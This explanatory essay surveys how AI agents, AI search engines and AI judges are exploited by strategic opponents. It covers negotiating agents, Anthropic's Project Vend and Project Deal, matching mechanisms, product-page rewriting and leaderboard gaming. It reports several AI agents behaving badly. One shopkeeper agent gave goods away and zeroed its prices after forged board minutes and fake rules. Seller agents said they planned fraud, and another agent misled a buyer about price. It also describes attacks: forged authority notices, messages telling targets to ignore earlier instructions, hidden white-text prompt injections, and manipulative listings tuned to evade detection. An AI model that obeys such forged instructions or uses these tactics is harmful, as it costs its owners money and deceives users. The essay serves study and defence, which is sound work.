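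Payments can preserve the compromise. A standard method in economics is to charge each group for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose two companies share a model. The first would pay 6,000 dollars to have version A instead of B, and the second would pay 4,000 to have B. The developer chooses A and charges the first company 4,000. If the second company had claimed that B was worth 7,000 to it, it would have got B but paid 6,000 for something worth 4,000. The Llama-2 experiments also tested a mechanism under which each group does best by reporting honestly. Charging may be practical when a few companies fine-tune a model together, but it hardly suits members of the public who click on the answer they prefer.

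Whether raters exaggerate in practice probably depends on what they have at stake. A paid annotator who never uses the finished model has little to gain, while a company or political group that rates a public chatbot could gain a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that many raters were inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether an answer was harmful. The inconsistency is evidence of carelessness or uncertainty, not strategy, but the result suggests that a fairly small group of determined raters could change many labels, and that a developer might mistake their exaggerations for ordinary noise.

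## AI agents facing customers and trading partners

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as making an offer or placing an order. Customers and trading partners can write to a company's agent, and its next move depends on what it has just read, so a single message can lose the company money. By contrast, a seller who wants to steer a bidding program in an auction needs a long series of auctions, because the program reacts only to prices and results.

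### An opponent that keeps whatever pays

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang et al., March 2026) measured how much such messages can cost. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The attacker was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a search program improved the attacker's instructions over five rounds. In each round, the program wrote three variants of every set of instructions it had kept, tried each variant against the target agent, and kept the four that earned the attacker the most on average. The attacker's profit was the only feedback the program received, and no judge labeled messages as dishonest.

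The attacker and the target could exchange messages and offers for up to ten turns in each of four games:

- **Bargaining.** As in the earlier examples, the players split 100 units and each has a private cost of 30, which leaves 40 to share.
- **Trade.** The attacker wants to rent a graphics processor for a day. The rental is worth 80 to it and costs the target 40 to provide.
- **Auction.** Each player makes one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to both of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
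- **Shared project.** A project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each secretly commits a contribution, and both get their money back if the total falls short.

The targets were six language models instructed to maximise their own payoff. Each played 20 test games against the attacker with its original instructions and 20 against the attacker with the best instructions the search had found. The table shows average results in the bargaining game. The last column gives each target's result after a defence described below.

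| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker gained about half of the 40 units, so an owner who tested an agent only against this ordinary opponent would have concluded that it bargained well. After the search, the attacker gained between 39 and 65. To gain 65, it took 95 of the 100 units and the target accepted 5, which was 25 less than the target would have received by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B accepted that split in all 20 test games.

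The attacker made the least profit against GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's owner would have lost more than Kimi-K2's. Every deal leaves 40 units to share, yet the two averages in GPT-5.2's row add up to only 26. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games, losing roughly 20 units each time, and no deal in the other 7. Kimi-K2 apparently made a deal in every game, but on much better terms. A low profit for the attacker can therefore mean either that the agent bargains well or that it often walks away.

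The search raised the attacker's average profit against all six models in the other three games too. GPT-OSS-120B again did worst. In the shared project, it paid the full 100 in every test game for a project worth 70 to it. In the trade game, the attacker's average profit against it rose from 29 to 60, which implies that it charged about half of what renting out the processor cost it. GPT-5.2 did best in the trade game, limiting the attacker's average profit to 37.

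### Forged notices and ordinary haggling

Many of the attacker's messages imitated an authority. Some posed as notices from the people running the test and warned that further haggling would count against the target. Others misstated the rules. In the bargaining game, for example, the attacker claimed that the screen showed the two shares the wrong way round, so that a 95–5 split in its own favour appeared to favour the target. In the auction, it claimed that each unit of a bid stood for ten dollars, which made a tiny bid seem reasonable.

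The attacker also used tactics that any human buyer might try, such as making a very low first offer, citing a cheaper supplier, setting a deadline, or asking about the seller's lowest price. Sometimes it proposed an even split.

Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injection, and that many of its messages would look harmless to a security filter. However, in each of the four games, at least one group of tactics they identified used false instructions, often telling the target to ignore earlier ones. A filter that blocked such instructions would probably have prevented some of the losses, though it would have done little about an invented deadline or a false claim about units.

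### Written rules as a defence

Wang and colleagues then used the attacks to protect the targets. They selected games in which the target ended up worse off than with no deal or, in the auction, the attacker won with a bid of 5 or less. They showed these games to the target model and had it summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to its instructions and changed nothing else.

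In the bargaining game, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's average from −25 to 7, and all six models now gained on average. The targets' average results also became positive in the trade and shared-project games. In the auction, the attacker no longer won any game with a bid of 5 or less.

The main limit of these results is that the hardened agents faced the same attacker that had produced the examples. KataGo's defended versions also beat the attackers they had trained against, then lost to new ones. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence, without figures, that their hardened agents did well in most settings when the search began again, and that a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and defence.

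The hardened agents earned only 1.6 to 9.3 units in the bargaining game, compared with the 20 that an equal split would have given them. The rule mentioned earlier, never to accept less than 30 units, would have prevented every loss in that game. Ordinary software can enforce that limit regardless of what messages the other side sends. But the rule only stops deals that are worse than no deal, and it would not help in the auction, where the targets' mistake was to bid too little.

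### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent on real customers. In the first phase, reported in June 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers by chat. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

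In the second phase, the agent ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business grew to several machines in three cities. It now rarely lost money in any week. According to Anthropic's December 2025 report, the agent dealt much better with honest customers but was still easy to fool. When employees voted on a name for its new AI supervisor, one claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. The agent accepted this, then confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive.

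Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. Their newsroom hosted the agent for three weeks from mid-November 2025, and Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima republished. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

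The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had the AI supervisor, refused requests for discounts for a while. Then a reporter sent it a forged document that gave the business's purpose as bringing joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never happened. In the minutes, the board suspended the supervisor's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on to the supervisor, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

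These trials show what determined people can do, but they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary shop would lose. Anthropic wanted its staff and the reporters to look for weaknesses, and nobody risked a job or a criminal charge by forging board minutes. One Anthropic manager told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions the public uses. He and Andon Labs also suggested that the long chat history had made it lose track of its goals. But the reporters stood to gain only snacks and amusement. People who could make a living from such tricks might put in more effort, and they would have a reason to keep quiet about what worked.

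### Which changes helped the shop

Anthropic considers adding procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to research both before replying. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Other changes gave the agent better information or left customers fewer opportunities to exploit it. Its stock list now showed what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss by mistake. It could send customers a payment link and collect the money before ordering. Firmer instructions led it to give fewer discounts, though Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of asking for them and moved on to other tricks. The company made these changes alongside the switch to better models, so its figures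 can't show how much each one contributed.

The supervisor helped much less. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of the supervisor.

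Anthropic attributes this to the supervisor running on the same model as the shopkeeper and sharing its blind spots. For example, when an employee proposed that the shop fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, both agents responded enthusiastically. A human colleague then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to treat customers as a friend would, and the supervisor, as a second copy of the model, had the same training.

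The supervisor also lacked independent information. In the newsroom, it heard about the board's decision from the shopkeeper, which had heard about it from the person who forged the minutes. A second opinion is more useful when it draws on something the customer can't supply, such as an official list of directors. Payment links work for a similar reason, since falsely claiming to have paid doesn't make the money arrive.

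PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs project with more at stake, a café in Stockholm where the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations.

### Worse prices without any trickery

An owner can also lose money when nobody tries to deceive the agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend and instructions based on a short interview with its owner. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

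All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are about an eighth of the average price of $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic's estimates could be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

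The people with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they ranked them without knowing which was which. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference.

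Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Wang and colleagues' written rules had a much larger effect, perhaps because they warned against particular mistakes instead of asking for a tougher attitude.

### What negotiating agents get wrong

Laboratory studies suggest some reasons agents get poor deals. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as seller and as buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer.

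When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the first offer correlated strongly with the final price (0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the first number mentioned has too much influence on what follows. The correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring, because a seller who starts high may also hold out for longer. But the models also tended to open with the same few round numbers, such as 50, whatever the item had cost them, so the first offer often contained little useful information.

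In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were given information about their counterparty's preferences did not reliably get better deals, even though they understood the information and mentioned it early in their reasoning. Suppose a shop's agent knows that a supplier badly wants a later delivery date. A good negotiator would offer the later date in return for a lower price. The agents in the study often made such concessions without asking for anything valuable in return. When Cosentino and colleagues required them to state an exchange of this kind before each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

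AI agents negotiate better in some ways as models become more capable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) examined negotiations over supply contracts and found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse than no deal. But *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compared agents with optimal play in auctions, markets and public goods games, and found that the agents still conceded too much and gave way under pressure.

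Agents can also mislead their trading partners. *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the buyer and the seller. The seller could have accepted $1.29 but told the buyer that $1.95 was a fair price. Still, the paper concludes that agents exploit private information less fully than game theory predicts.

Owners can also train an agent to bargain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026) trained a fairly small buying agent and tested it against a seller who begged for a quick sale. The trained agent scored 0.70 on the paper's main measure, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4, a much more powerful general model, and about zero for the same agent before training. It closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 (77% compared with 89%) but got much better prices. The seller did not adapt to the trained buyer,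 so the test doesn't show how well a seller would do after finding that begging no longer worked.

### Mechanisms that make honesty pay

A marketplace can change the rules of the deal instead of improving the agent. A set of rules that turns people's reports or bids into a result is called a mechanism. Like a training method, a mechanism is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting what they want. People then can't gain by bluffing against an agent, and the agent doesn't need to be good at bluffing.

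The simplest example is a fixed price. Suppose a platform sets the price of a day's processor rental at 60, and the buyer and seller can each only accept or refuse. A buyer who values the rental at 80 and a seller whose cost is 40 both accept. Neither can change the price, so neither has a reason to lie. But a fixed price also prevents some deals that would benefit both sides. If the seller's cost were 65, both would gain from a price of 70, but the seller would refuse 60.

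A second-price auction loses fewer deals. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If they all bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 65, gaining 25. Bidding 80 instead would not lower the price, and bidding below 65 would lose the item. Bidding more than 90 would matter only if someone else did too, and if the first bidder then won, they would pay more than the item was worth to them.

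Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this auction 30 times with each of two small models from Meta. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder still won every auction, because even 75 beats the second bidder's 65. If the second bidder had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. A marketplace that checked only who won would have missed these bidding errors.

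#### Matching people to jobs and schools

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash represented five applicants for places at five companies, high schools or nurseries. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences, which made it as easy as possible to work out a profitable lie.

In deferred acceptance, one of the mechanisms tested, each applicant submits a ranking of companies, and a program sends her application to her first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, whose applications go to their next choices. A company can still drop the applicant it is holding if one it prefers applies later. The process stops when there are no more rejections. An applicant risks nothing by ranking a popular company first, because a rejection there does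 not harm her chances at her second choice.

The agents reported their true rankings 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people in the same settings in an earlier experiment. They did so at least 99% of the time under another strategyproof mechanism, in which applicants choose in random order. The rate for that mechanism was 40% to 60% in studies of people, although those studies used different instructions.

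The agents also lied when it benefited them. In the Boston mechanism, a company's first acceptances are final, so an applicant rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already full. The agents often misreported their rankings under this rule, and many of those that did got a better place. If a marketplace relies on people being too honest or too confused to exploit a flawed mechanism, AI agents might exploit it thoroughly.

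Theory predicted the agents' honesty less reliably when the mechanism was complicated. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priority at different companies, is strategyproof, but Gemini's agents were honest under it only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under a rival mechanism that is not strategyproof. Across all the mechanisms, the agents were honest slightly less often when the problem was worded in terms of jobs than when it was worded in terms of schools or nurseries.

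Hoshino and colleagues noticed that some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. The models had presumably learned about these mechanisms from their training data, so they may be less reliable with new ones.

#### When opponents can still send messages

In these auction and matching tests, the agents submitted a bid or a ranking without hearing from their competitors. Wang and colleagues' attacker won auctions by sending false messages about how bidding worked. A second-price auction would not stop that, because an agent that treats each unit as ten dollars will bid far too little under any rule. A strategyproof mechanism removes the reward for lying about one's own preferences, but the marketplace also has to ensure that its agents get the rules from a source competitors can't imitate.

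*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026) compared several sets of trading rules for a market of agents and found that one based on mediation worked best. It then added agents instructed to disrupt the market with messages, and tried six successive versions of the instructions. Simple lies did little harm because honest agents trusted the public record of trades more than unsupported claims. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades from the record but invented bad motives for them, and also sent large offers that wasted the honest agents' time, which together lowered those agents' gains by 13.3%. The saboteurs aimed to cause harm rather than make a profit, so this figure is a better guide to the worst case than to ordinary competitors.

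### Deposits for false claims

A marketplace can also penalize lying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which only the seller knows whether a product is good or cheap. A seller earns $4 by selling a good product and $6 by passing off a cheap one as good. Buyers can leave ratings, but these appear only after a delay and matter little to a seller who is about to leave. When asked about their plans, all the selling agents said they intended to take advantage of this near the end.

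The researchers then let sellers back a claim of good quality with an 8-dollar deposit. A buyer can pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and receives the deposit if the claim was false. A dishonest seller who faces a challenge with probability p earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest seller's 4 dollars once p exceeds 25%. The deposit works like the customer's account in the refund game, except that the money goes to the deceived buyer, who therefore has a reason to check.

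The average number of fraudulent sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485, partly because buyers were willing to buy more. The agents all used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers ran each version of the market only five times, so they treat the results as indicating the direction of the effects, not their precise size.

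Lei and colleagues also pressured the sellers with messages about higher fees, debts or a price war. With deposits, fraud almost vanished when the messages were about fees or debts. When they were about a price war, fraud was nearly as common with deposits (8.0 sales) as without them (9.8). They suggest that thin profit margins make honesty less attractive, but the platform set all the prices in this simulation, so the messages did not change anyone's margin. If the difference was not due to chance, the selling agents were responding to talk of a price war even though fraud was no more profitable than before.

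## Content written to sway AI search, shopping agents and AI judges

People can exploit an AI agent without talking to it. When a shopper asks an assistant to find a sturdy soup bowl, the assistant reads web pages, product listings and reviews, and sellers wrote much of that material. A crockery shop can rewrite its product page to suit the assistant, and a contestant can tailor an answer to the AI model that will score it. The owner here is the shopper, or whoever relies on the score, and the strategic opponents are the people who write what the model reads.

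### From a web page to a recommendation

An AI search engine first decides whether to search the web at all. If it does, it retrieves pages that match the question, puts the most promising ones in order and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes a page's chance of a citation as a product:

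$$\Pr(\text{cited})=\Pr(\text{search})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{search})\times\Pr(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose an engine searches the web for half of all questions about bowls, retrieves the shop's page in 20% of those searches, and cites it 40% of the time when it does. The page then has a 4% chance of being cited in the answer to a question about bowls. If the shop's rewrite raises the citation rate to 50% but makes the page match fewer searches, cutting the retrieval rate to 15%, that chance falls to 3.75%.

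Martinez describes a similar result in SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents. Rewriting body text so that the model would favor a page made the page about 9% less likely to be among the 20 that the engine retrieved, and final citations fell by 6%.

Once a model is reading a page, the page is much more persuasive if it answers the question directly. In a 2024 study by Wan and others, models that read conflicting pages often put more weight on how directly a page addressed the question than on signs of credibility, such as scientific references. This helps sellers, because making a page more direct is easier than getting an independent laboratory to praise their products.

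### Honest rewriting, false claims and hidden instructions

The shop might add true and useful details to its page, such as that the bowl is 15 centimetres wide and dishwasher-safe. It might falsely claim that the bowl survived 500 drops in a laboratory. Or it might hide an instruction for any AI model to rank the bowl first, written in white text on a white background, which is a prompt injection.

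Martinez proposes four tests for separating honest optimisation from manipulation. The facts must be true, any statistics or reviews must be real, the page must inform readers rather than give instructions to the model, and the seller must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. The false laboratory claim fails the first two tests but passes the third, because it contains no instructions to the model.

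A filter for hidden instructions would miss a false claim on a web page, just as it would miss one made to a bargaining agent. To catch the lie, software would have to compare the claim with information from outside the page.

Hidden instructions are still worth filtering out. Nestaas and colleagues used planted text to get one system to recommend a fictitious camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0%. Martinez considers their work the strongest published demonstration on commercial systems, though those products have changed since then.

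### How much a rewrite helps

Marketers call this generative engine optimisation and often promise gains of up to 40%. Martinez traces the figure to the 2024 paper that introduced the term. The researchers gave a model five web pages and measured each page's share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations to a page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Because the researchers supplied the page to the model, the result doesn't show that an engine would find it or that anyone would click on it.

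Later tests found smaller effects. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods on about 16,000 documents in six areas, including shop products, books and news. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area significantly improved a document's position in the answer. The best one, which put a summary at the top of a shop's product description, raised the product by 0.36 places on average. Moving the same kind of description to the front of the list the model read raised it by 2.77 places. Ordinary search ranking determines that order, so it mattered far more than rewriting.

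Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had more success with stronger models in *E-GEO*. They collected 13,746 shopping requests, paired each with ten Amazon listings, and asked five models to rank the listings before and after rewriting one of them. When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the listing, given only a one-sentence request to improve its ranking, it rose about 0.6 places on average. It fell about 0.4 places when the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting. Puerto and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini for all rewriting, which may explain part of their poor results.

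Rewriting a listing in the style of an advertisement, as sellers might do by instinct, lowered its rank by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the model that ranked it. Bagga and colleagues then had a program repeatedly revise the rewriting instructions, using the resulting changes in rank as feedback. Fifteen sets of instructions that started out very different, including the one for advertisements, ended up giving much the same advice: keep to the facts, match the words buyers use and make the listing easy to scan.

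A better-written listing may help the shopper as well as the seller. The shopper loses only if a worse product displaces a better one, and you can't tell from a change in rank whether that happened. Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish that buyers are any more satisfied.

### When every seller rewrites

Products can't all rise in a ranking, because the positions of ten products always add up to 55. If one rises by two places, others must fall by two places in total. Puerto and colleagues increased the share of sellers who used the same method and found that the average gain shrank steadily, approaching zero when all of them used it.

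Sellers may still have to optimise their pages if their rivals do. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with five competing pages each. An unoptimised page got 20.0% of the answer when none of its rivals were optimised. Its share averaged 18.0% across tests with between zero and four optimised rivals.

The researchers also trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of rewriting styles. It raised a page's share to 32.6% when the four rival pages were unchanged, and this fell by only 11.4% when all four had been optimised with simpler methods. If all five pages used the new method, their average share would return to 20%, because the shares must add up to 100%.

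Rewriting may leave readers with worse information. An AI judge scored the faithfulness of the results at 8.29 without rewriting and 4.90 with the new method. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that this overstates the harm, because the score drops for any departure from the original page, including true additions. But they had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, an instruction that a dishonest seller would leave out.

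### Fake deals and fake shops

These weaknesses are more expensive in shopping agents, which can spend money based on what they read. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models over 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the fake about 42% of the time on average.

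A buyer choosing an agent would also want to know how often it buys genuine bargains, since an agent that never bought anything would avoid every fake. Some purchases of fake deals may also be mistakes that had little to do with the seller's skill, since agents tested by the payment company Visa failed nearly half of their shopping tasks (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*).

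Fraudsters' websites have already appeared in AI shopping results. The Guardian and the scam-detection service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT had led people to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, according to Android Authority. Customers who placed orders lost their money and exposed their payment details. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had a website, so people looking for it were easy to mislead. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* reports that the copies offered discounts of up to 80%. Ask Silver suspected that someone had planted the pages for ChatGPT to find, but ChatGPT could also have picked up pages that fraudsters built for human shoppers.

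These shops can mislead AI systems without hidden instructions. The security company F-Secure describes asking ChatGPT about a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its claims of a "retirement sale", a price cut from $199 to $59.99 and only six sweaters left, though it also mentioned some bad reviews and advised paying by credit card. All the false information was in the page's visible text, which was written for people.

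CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 2026) reports that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often can't tell the copies from the originals.

### Prices that take effort to compare

A seller can also profit from facts that an agent doesn't look up. Suppose a shop sells 250 grams of coffee for $6 and a kilogram for $16. The small bag looks cheaper but costs $24 per kilogram, so an agent that checks the price but not the weight makes the worse purchase.

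*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight language models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. Some had clear instructions to find the lowest price per weight, and others had a vaguer goal. In half the conditions, each request cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

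| Goal | Free to inspect | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspections were costly, the models often didn't check the package's weight. That can be reasonable, because an inspection that costs $10 isn't worth it to save a few dollars on coffee. But an agent that skips inspections to save money gives sellers a reason to make unfavourable details harder to find, for instance by putting the weight on a separate page. The experiment didn't include sellers who tried this, but it suggests a simple defence, which is to tell the agent exactly what to compare.

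*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that agents buy verified product information, but only when a fact is worth more to them than its price. If a $60 offer has a 10% chance of being fake, a check that always exposes fakes is worth up to $6. But the agent has to estimate that chance before it checks, and a convincing fake shop is designed to make the estimate too low.

### Checking what sellers write

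The simplest defence is to warn the model. Bagga and colleagues told their ranking models to penalise listings that looked misleading or manipulative, then tested 14 manipulative styles, including invented reviews, fake awards and hidden commands. The listings the models flagged most often generally did worst in the rankings. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while the other three models flagged fewer.

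An attacking program then adapted to the warning, starting from three manipulative styles and one ordinary one. After six rounds, the share of listings flagged had fallen by 60 percentage points on average, and the listings ranked 2.2 places higher than at the start. For the style that began as exaggerated praise, the share flagged fell from 100% to less than 8% because the program dropped the exaggeration. All three manipulative styles turned into careful, factual-sounding prose.

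Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this defence, sellers gain by improving their content. The result is good evidence that the defence works against hype, but weaker evidence that it works against lies, since a ranking model given only the listing can't distinguish a true measurement from a false one in the same neutral tone. Volunteers compared 100 rewritten listings with the originals and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness, but those listings were produced with ordinary rewriting instructions, not by the attacks.

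Comparing sources can catch some lies. Martinez reports that GRADA, a method that ranks retrieved documents using the relationships between them, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. But agreement is useful only if the sources are independent. A fraudster who can easily generate a fake shop can also generate ten fake reviews that agree with it. An agent looking for Russell & Bromley would have done better to check with Next, the retailer that had bought the brand.

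Martinez warns that stricter filters may penalise small businesses that honestly promote their products, while lenient ones favour whoever can produce the most text.

### Answers written for an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares work by people or other models, and its decisions can be worth money. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for trade between AI agents that holds a buyer's payment until an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. If a job pays $100 and a confident-sounding summary raises the chance of approval from 50% to 70%, the summary adds $20 to the seller's expected payment, even if the work is no better.

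Early AI judges were easy to fool. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that answered every question with the same irrelevant reply, designed to confuse the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular automatic test of language models.

Current judges can be accurate on ordinary material. Martinez cites a 2026 study whose AI fact-checker was right 95.6% of the time on a sample checked by hand. But a contestant can keep revising a bad answer until the judge passes it. The table shows the chance that at least one bad version passes, assuming the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and each version's chance is independent.

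| Versions allowed | One judge | Two independent judges, both of which must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |

Limiting submissions and adding a second judge both help a lot in this example. The second judge helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as Anthropic found when its AI shopkeeper and supervisor ran on the same model. Martinez advises researchers to use a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the answers, hide which answer is which, randomise their order and check a sample by hand. Keeping one measure that no judge controls, such as whether a customer clicked, also helps.

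### Selective submission and vote rigging

Public leaderboards often use human votes instead of an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. A developer can improve its ranking by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

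Luck alone can make private testing of many versions worthwhile. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, with a true rating of 1,300, and random variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 1,320 on average. Limiting testing to three versions would reduce the expected gain from about 20 points to about 8, and rating the chosen version again using only new votes would remove it. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from private testing reflects a better model, at least by voters' standards.

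A cruder method is to rig the votes that determine a model's rank. Rui Min and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names during voting, but a rigger may be able to recognise a model from its answers. Votes on other models can also help the rigger's favourite, because the leaderboard calculates all the ratings together, and a loss for a close rival can move the favourite up.

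A leaderboard can require voters to have an account and limit how often each account votes. With a limit of five votes a day, casting 300 votes would take one account 60 days, or 60 accounts one day. The protection depends on how hard or expensive it is to get another account, as it does when a customer caught abusing refunds opens a new one.

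## How to measure strategic robustness

To measure strategic robustness, a tester lets opponents try to profit from a system and records what its owner loses. Before testing, the tester decides who the opponents are and what they want, lists what they can do and how much money or effort each action takes, and chooses a benchmark. The tester then builds opponents, optimises them against the system, adds defences, and optimises new opponents against the defended system. A mistake at any of these steps can make a weak system look safe.

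### Opponents, moves and costs

An AI agent that handles refunds may face a customer who lies once to get $40, a professional who files false claims all day, and a competitor who wants to disrupt the shop. Testing only against people like the competitor is a common mistake, because a tester who is trying to crash the agent may overlook a small overpayment that the professional could collect a thousand times.

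The tester also has to decide how much the opponents know. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play card games against fixed programs. In five games small enough to solve, they scored each model from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read the program's strategy and 0.81 when it could not. Customers can often learn how a system behaves, so it is safer to assume that they know it well.

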